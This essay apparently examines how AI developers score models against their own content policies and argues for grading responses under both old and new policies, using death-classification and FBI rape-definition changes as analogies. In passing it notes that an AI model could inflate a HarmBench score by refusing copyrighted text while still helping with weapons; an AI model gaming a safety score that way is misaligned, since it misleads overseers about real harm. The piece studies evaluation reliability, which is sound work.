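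Defenders also argue that critics overlook what restrictions take away from people. Jang writes that broad restrictions always feel safest, but they deprive people of humour, small pleasures and uses that nobody at the company had imagined. In March 2025, Willison (2025) agreed in particular with Jang's view that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what people may create. Sam Altman made a similar point about erotica, writing that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune.

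These are good reasons to loosen a rule, but they don't make the percentage a better measure. A not_unsafe score gives a model no credit for being useful. Altman's remark also weakens the score a little, because if nobody elected OpenAI to settle such questions, conforming to its answers is limited evidence of safety.

The last defence of using current rules is that revisions often make the test harder. The GPT-5.1 card that frustrated Willison included two recently added categories, mental health and emotional reliance, and OpenAI has also added rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18. A company that only wanted flattering scores would have little reason to do this. This counts against bad faith, but it doesn't make the score a better guide to harm, because a score can fall after the rules tighten even if the model does no more damage than before.

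In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a research post for the governance institute GovAI, Chan supports publishing evidence of adherence but warns that pressure to show it could lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. A company that promises only to "treat sensitive topics with care" will find it easier to score 99% than one that promises never to confirm a user's delusion. Readers who compare only the percentages may therefore favour the company whose rules are easiest to follow.

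It is fair to score a model by its developer's current rules to check whether the developer has kept its word. But that score does not by itself show that the model causes less harm or behaves as users expect.

### Does the model follow its rules?

To support this claim, a developer needs the text of the rules, prompts that cover them, and a grader that applies them as intended. Guo and Wolfe's test for the Model Spec comes fairly close to meeting these needs. It has 596 prompts for 225 specific requirements, covering every section that concerns text. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median is 6 or 7.

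GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Guo and Wolfe expected some increase because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. OpenAI calls this effect small but doesn't give its size. The results offer some support for calling it small, because GPT-5 Thinking came out before the Spec revisions of autumn 2025 but scored slightly higher than the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking (87%). If the new rules strongly favoured newer models, the order would probably be reversed. However, GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader and may have been lenient with its own answers.

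Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six companies and found little difference between the scores from a company's own judge and the average from three companies' judges. When each company's model judged its own answers by the company's rules, Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. The Google rules were from 2022 and may no longer apply to its models. Anthropic's models also followed OpenAI's Spec better overall than OpenAI's models did, so a developer's rules don't automatically favour its own models. However, the researchers had used GPT-4.1 to try out prompts while building the test, which may have made it harder for OpenAI's models.

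The choice of grader can matter far more than this. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected responses from 13 open models to the prompts of five benchmarks, then scored all the responses with each benchmark's grader. The grader from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, labeled about 97% of the responses to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, because it counts almost any answer as unsafe. The grader from JailbreakBench, which looks for specific harmful details, labeled about 12% of the same responses unsafe.

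All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, so a tester who picks one to avoid relying on developers' definitions still partly relies on them. The benchmarks also apply those categories differently. Their rankings of the models were similar on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but much less similar on hate, harassment and violence (0.39), political campaigning (0.37) and privacy (0.29). A claim that a model follows a privacy rule needs evidence about that specific rule, because the benchmarks' agreement on fraud doesn't extend to privacy.

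### Does the model cause less harm?

A count of violations isn't enough to support this claim, because some violations are much worse than others. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% of them score safety only as pass or fail and ignore severity.

A model's score also depends on the mix of requests in the test. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined 81 AI models' results on HarmBench to see whether its score reflects a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. A statistical model with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen results with an error of 0.258, against 0.322 for the best single-trait model. Of the 398 requests analysed, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm.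 An AI model could therefore raise its score considerably by refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, while remaining just as willing to help with a weapon.

Evidence of harm also has to come from real use. Adler wants OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a new version of its model gave fewer undesirable responses than the old one, which shows how well the model follows OpenAI's rules. But it published the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as Adler wrote in a passage that Deepfake Watch quotes. That comparison would come closer to measuring harm. Even a falling rate of distress wouldn't prove that the model had helped, because the people who use ChatGPT also change.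 Proving it would require comparing similar users who had received different responses.

Meta's experience suggests that regular reports don't end the argument. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content remained "largely unchanged for most problem areas". If Meta used its new rules to measure prevalence, newly permitted posts no longer counted as violations.

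The digital rights group SMEX replied that a company that removes fewer minor violations will make fewer mistakes, so the better numbers didn't necessarily mean a safer platform. But not every figure improved. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes. Later that year several prevalence figures rose again, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Figures from real use can therefore depend on the rules and the graders as much as test scores do.

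### Does the model behave as users expect?

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing two responses at a time, random rankings would agree about half the time.

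Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI has revised its rules on the first two, and a revision to either could easily move the rules away from what some users want. OpenAI concedes that participants judged the responses in isolation and did not, for example, weigh erotica against children's safety.

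The survey compares people's preferences with the rules. It doesn't test whether OpenAI's current models behave as people prefer, since three of the four responses were written to represent different opinions and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Multiplying the 80% by the 89% from Guo and Wolfe's test wouldn't answer that question either, because the two figures come from different prompts.

People can also expect behaviour they dislike. A more direct test would ask users to predict how a model will respond to a request, then compare their predictions with what it does. After a rule change, users who had learned the old rules would make more wrong predictions, even if the model followed the new rules perfectly. Chan gives the example of parents who read a developer's rules to decide whether their child should use a model. A high adherence score helps them only if the developer tested the model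 in conversations with children and scored it against the version of the rules that the parents read.

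## How can rates be compared across a rule change?

Developers usually handle a rule change by rerunning their older models and reporting the new scores next to the latest model's. If every model gets the same prompts and grader, a difference within the table can't come from a policy change between launches. Readers still can't compare the new scores with those in earlier reports. The blogger thezvi complained that many measurements in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card are incompatible with past cards, which makes it hard to tell whether a score is good.

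Rerunning also hides what the new rules permit. Suppose a developer used to forbid answering questions about how car thieves work and now permits a general overview. The old model always refuses and the new one always gives the overview. Both responses are acceptable under the new policy, so both models score 100%. The table therefore doesn't show the change, which some readers would welcome and others would object to.

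### Two models, two policies, four rates

Double scoring means grading the same responses under both the old and the new policy. With two models, this gives four rates:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A | B |
| New model | C | D |

A is the figure from the earlier launch, and D is the figure from the new one. A table of rerun models contains B and D. Developers don't normally publish C. In the invented example with 400 requests, C was the 31.25% that revealed the new model's extra answers.

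| Rates compared | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| A and B | How the rule change reclassifies the old model's responses |
| C and D | How the rule change reclassifies the new model's responses |
| A and C | How behaviour changed, judged by the old rules |
| B and D | How behaviour changed, judged by the new rules |
| A and D | Both changes mixed together |

The developer has to measure all four rates on the same prompts. It has to keep the prompts that it now considers legitimate and add some for anything it has newly banned. It also has to save the responses, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt. If the developer generates new responses for the second grading, chance will account for part of the gap between A and B. Saved responses also remain available after the developer has retired the old model.

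OpenAI already does something similar for health questions. Its HealthBench test tends to reward long answers, so the GPT-5.6 card reports scores with and without an adjustment for length. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than GPT-5.5 with the adjustment (57.0 to 56.5) and lower without it (55.6 to 58.4). A reader who saw only the adjusted scores would not know that the ranking depends on the adjustment.

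### Deaths under two classifications

Government statisticians have used double scoring for decades. The United States records causes of death using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which experts revise about every ten years. In 1999 the country switched from the ninth revision to the tenth, which has about 8,000 categories, up from 5,000. The tenth revision also changed some rules for choosing the underlying cause when a death certificate lists several conditions.

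Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect of the switch. They took 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996, about 80% of that year's deaths, which already had codes from the ninth revision. They then coded the same certificates under the tenth, mostly with software, and calculated a ratio for each cause:

comparability ratio = deaths under the tenth revision / deaths under the ninth revision

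For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was 0.6982. The tenth revision more often treats pneumonia as a consequence of another condition on the certificate, such as heart disease or cancer, and counts the death under that condition instead. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives an estimate of what it would have been under the new rules:

| Influenza and pneumonia | Deaths | Change to 1999 |
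|---|---|---|
| 1998, ninth revision | 91,871 | −30.7% |
| 1998, adjusted to the tenth revision | 64,144 | −0.7% |
| 1999, tenth revision | 63,686 | |

Reclassification explains all but 458 of the apparent drop of 28,185 deaths between the two published counts. A direct comparison of the counts would show a fall of almost a third.

The published 1998 count corresponds to rate A, the adjusted 1998 count estimates rate B, and the 1999 count corresponds to rate D. A developer could calculate the same kind of ratio by dividing the old model's violations under the new policy by its violations under the old policy.

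Such a ratio can go out of date. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.5536, mainly because the tenth revision moved deaths into that category from presenile dementia. But doctors were reporting "Alzheimer's-type dementia" more often each year, and Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio would have been at least 1.69 for deaths in 1998 and could have reached 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

This problem is probably worse for AI models, because developers train them to follow the new policy. The model will give more of the answers that the revision permits, so a ratio based on the old model's responses won't convert the new model's score correctly. The developer has to grade the new model's own responses under both policies.

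A rule change can reclassify many cases and still leave the ratio close to 1. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, although many deaths moved into the category from pneumonia and others moved out, for example to HIV. Similarly, if a policy revision permits 40 of 1,000 responses that used to be violations and forbids 40 that used to be acceptable, the violation rate stays the same although 80 verdicts have changed. Developers should therefore report how many verdicts changed in each direction.

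The CDC, the US public health agency, advises that applying these overall ratios to deaths in a particular age group, race or sex may be inappropriate, because the mix of causes differs between groups. A policy change could likewise affect a model's responses to teenagers much more than its responses to adults, so an overall ratio may not suit both groups.

Anderson and colleagues also had to make both counts cover the same conditions as far as possible, so they assigned codes from the ninth revision to each of the 113 causes on the new list. OpenAI would have to do the same for its hate scores, for example by combining the old hate and harassment tests before comparing them with the merged category.

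Some of the measured change came from coding software that had misclassified some deaths from viral hepatitis and tuberculosis. A faulty AI grader could have the same effect, and readers would mistake its errors for a change in policy.

### Rape under two definitions

The FBI compiles national crime statistics from police reports. Until 2013 its main reporting system used a definition of rape from 1927, "carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". The definition that replaced it covers victims of either sex, includes oral and anal penetration and penetration with an object, and depends on lack of consent rather than force.

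The FBI's *Rape addendum* estimates the effect of this change using a second, more detailed reporting system. That system already recorded the additional offences separately, so the FBI could count the same 2013 data under either definition:

| Offences in the 2013 data | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rape of women and girls | 26,994 | 26,994 |
| Rape of men and boys | | 611 |
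| Sodomy | | 7,602 |
| Sexual assault with an object | | 3,043 |
| Total | 26,994 | 38,250 |

The new definition raised the count by 41.7%. The FBI warned that this figure was only a general guide, because the 6,328 agencies using the detailed system had not been shown to represent the country. It still used their data to adjust figures for states where some agencies had adopted the new definition and others hadn't. It kept its trend tables on the old definition because it had only one year of data under the new one.

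The Department of Justice had planned for this overlap. It announced that the FBI would keep collecting data under the old definition until people better understood the statistical differences between the old and new definitions.

Keeping two sets of figures later caused a serious error. Illinois State Police's *Updated Rape Information on the CDE* (2024) explains that the FBI discovered its Crime Data Explorer website had been adding together the counts under the old and new definitions. The website displayed 198,687 rapes for 2023 instead of 120,437. The displayed totals rose by 13.6% between 2017 and 2023, whereas the corrected totals fell by 7.5%. The FBI decided to show only old-definition counts for years before 2013, both counts for 2013 to 2017, and only new-definition counts after that.

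As in the detailed police records, a grader of AI responses could record the facts on which a verdict depends, rather than only "violation" or "no violation". This could make the test results easier to reuse after a rule change. For a piece of fiction, the facts might include whether it is sexually explicit, whether the user is an adult and whether the request has an educational purpose. If the developer later permitted erotica for adults, it could work out the new verdicts from these records without grading the responses again. This works only for distinctions that the developer thought to record.

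### Can a model grade by an old policy?

If a developer didn't record such facts, it has to grade the saved responses again. Language models that read a written policy make this practical. In October 2025 OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download. A user supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A developer could supply the old policy to score responses under it.

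OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test that comes close to this. OpenAI ran the models on a moderation dataset that it had released in 2022, using its internal policies but adapting one of them to account for later changes. Both models had an F1 score of 82.9%. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations, with recall, the share of violations that the grader finds.)

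They did much worse in a test where they had to apply several policies at once:

| Grader | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal grader | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |

A single wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong, so these models were more accurate on each policy than the table suggests. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used. If there were ten, with independent errors, a grader that labeled each one correctly 92.6% of the time would get all ten right about 46% of the time. But even a 7% error rate is larger than many of the differences developers report between successive models.

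OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform a model that reasons from the policy text. A developer that used such a classifier under its old policy should therefore keep the classifier.

Double scoring also depends on the grader changing its verdicts when the rules change. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in more than 20 models. The researchers wrote four sets of rules for different kinds of website and applied them to 2,000 posts. One set, for a shopping site, bans all insults. Another, for the live chat at video game tournaments, bans sexist insults and a few kinds of hate and discrimination but permits other insults. A rude post can therefore break the shopping site's rules and still be acceptable in the live chat.

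GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules but 0.51 under the tournament rules, so almost half of the posts it flagged under the tournament rules were acceptable. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may react to how toxic the words sound instead of applying the rule they were given.

A grader with this tendency would underestimate the effect of a looser policy. Suppose a revision makes 50 of 1,000 saved responses acceptable, but the grader still marks 20 of them as violations. The measured violation rate falls by 3 percentage points instead of 5. If a developer has trained its grader on the new policy, the grader might make the opposite error and accept responses that the old policy forbade.

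Extra reasoning had mixed results in GMP. It raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 score from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. Giving models two worked examples raised the average across six models by 0.03.

The benchmark is only indirect evidence about double scoring. Its rules vary between websites rather than over time, and it tests the grading of online posts rather than chatbot answers. Many of those posts were merged from shorter texts by a language model. The reference labels came mostly from three language models, and human experts decided the cases where all three disagreed. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Still, a developer that wants to grade by an old policy should first have people check a sample of the verdicts under each version. Much of that sample should be responses that the two policies treat differently, because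 a grader can agree with people on every easy case and still get the effect of the revision wrong.

### Forecasts for everyday use

OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model, gives an estimate of how much a rule change matters in ordinary conversations. Double scoring on difficult prompts doesn't show this. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, while disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

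OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5 conversations and compared the two simulations, so any flaw in the method that affects both models equally largely cancels out. The rates in the GPT-5.5 simulation typically differed from those in GPT-5.5's actual responses by a factor of 1.2.

The graders apply OpenAI's current policy to both models, so comparing 0.05% with 0.07% is like comparing B with D. This comparison doesn't show how much a recent rule change has affected either figure.

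OpenAI could find out by grading the simulated responses again under the old policy. This would give the four rates for everyday use, where a policy change affects the most people. But OpenAI might have to keep users' conversations for longer, which would reduce their privacy, even though the method uses only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data.

Changes to the measuring method can also make forecasts impossible to check. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but by the time of the GPT-5.6 card it had made "significant changes" to its simulation pipeline. Because of these changes, it considered the forecasts incomparable with GPT-5.5's real rates and didn't validate them. It didn't mention a change of policy. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks in future cards.

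A developer can check its forecasts against real rates if it keeps the method fixed. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues froze the instructions for their graders and later used them on real conversations, so they could compare forecast and outcome for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulated forecasts came closer than a prediction of no change for 11 of the 20, and were no better overall. They did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases.

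If OpenAI had also run its old pipeline on a sample of GPT-5.5 conversations, it could probably have checked those forecasts too. That would be like the FBI collecting data under its old definition for a few more years.

### What a system card would have to disclose

A reader who wants to compare scores across a rule change needs to know:

- which version of the policy applies to each score, and what the latest revision permitted or banned
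- the four rates for each category, and the number of prompts
- how many verdicts the revision changed in each direction
- which grader the developer used, and how often it agreed with human reviewers under each policy
- which snapshot of each model the developer tested, with what settings, and whether it reran older models or copied their scores

OpenAI already publishes some information in a similar form. In the change log of its GPT-6 Astra card, for example, OpenAI recorded that it had clarified its description of the alignment tests six days after publication. It could keep a similar log for its policies, prompts and graders. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reported results against safety standards for teenagers alongside the general ones.

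Grading a test set twice should cost little, even with a model that reasons about a policy. Such grading is expensive at scale, and OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. But a test set is tiny compared with the traffic of a product like ChatGPT, and some categories in the Production Benchmarks appear to contain fewer than 100 conversations. Human checks of the grader would cost more, as would regrading hundreds of thousands of simulated responses, though a developer could regrade a sample.

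Developers also have good reasons to keep their prompts secret, such as the risk that the prompts leak into training data. They can publish the four rates without revealing the prompts, but outsiders then have to trust the figures.

Public conversations offer a partial check. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, with each of three newer models. On average, the estimates differed from real rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better. These estimates are too imprecise to confirm a small improvement, but they could reveal a large discrepancy.

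Outsiders could save a model's answers to WildChat prompts and have gpt-oss-safeguard grade them under two public versions of OpenAI's Model Spec. This comparison would miss any distinctions that exist only in OpenAI's internal policies. OpenAI has already released some of its teen-safety policies as prompts for graders, covering subjects such as graphic violence and romantic role-play, though developers may worry that publishing internal policies would help people evade them.

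A developer may also object to being judged by a rule it has abandoned, especially if the rule was bad. If an old policy forbade instructions for CPR, a model that gave them would score worse under that policy for doing something useful. The old-policy score still helps compare two launches, provided the developer explains why it changed the rule. Scoring one launch under both policies is enough to connect the earlier figures with the later ones, so the developer can drop the old policy at the next launch. The FBI's mistake is a reason to label the two sets of scores clearly and never combine them.

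California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. If they materially change their published safety framework, they must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But these frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a developer could loosen its rules on erotica or insults without having to disclose the change under that requirement.

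For the most capable models, companies that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to tell the EU's AI Office which topics a model should refuse to discuss. The AI Office could therefore see how a company's rules had changed even if the public couldn't. Neither the California law nor the EU code, as adopted in 2025, requires developers to score the same responses under both an old and a new content policy.
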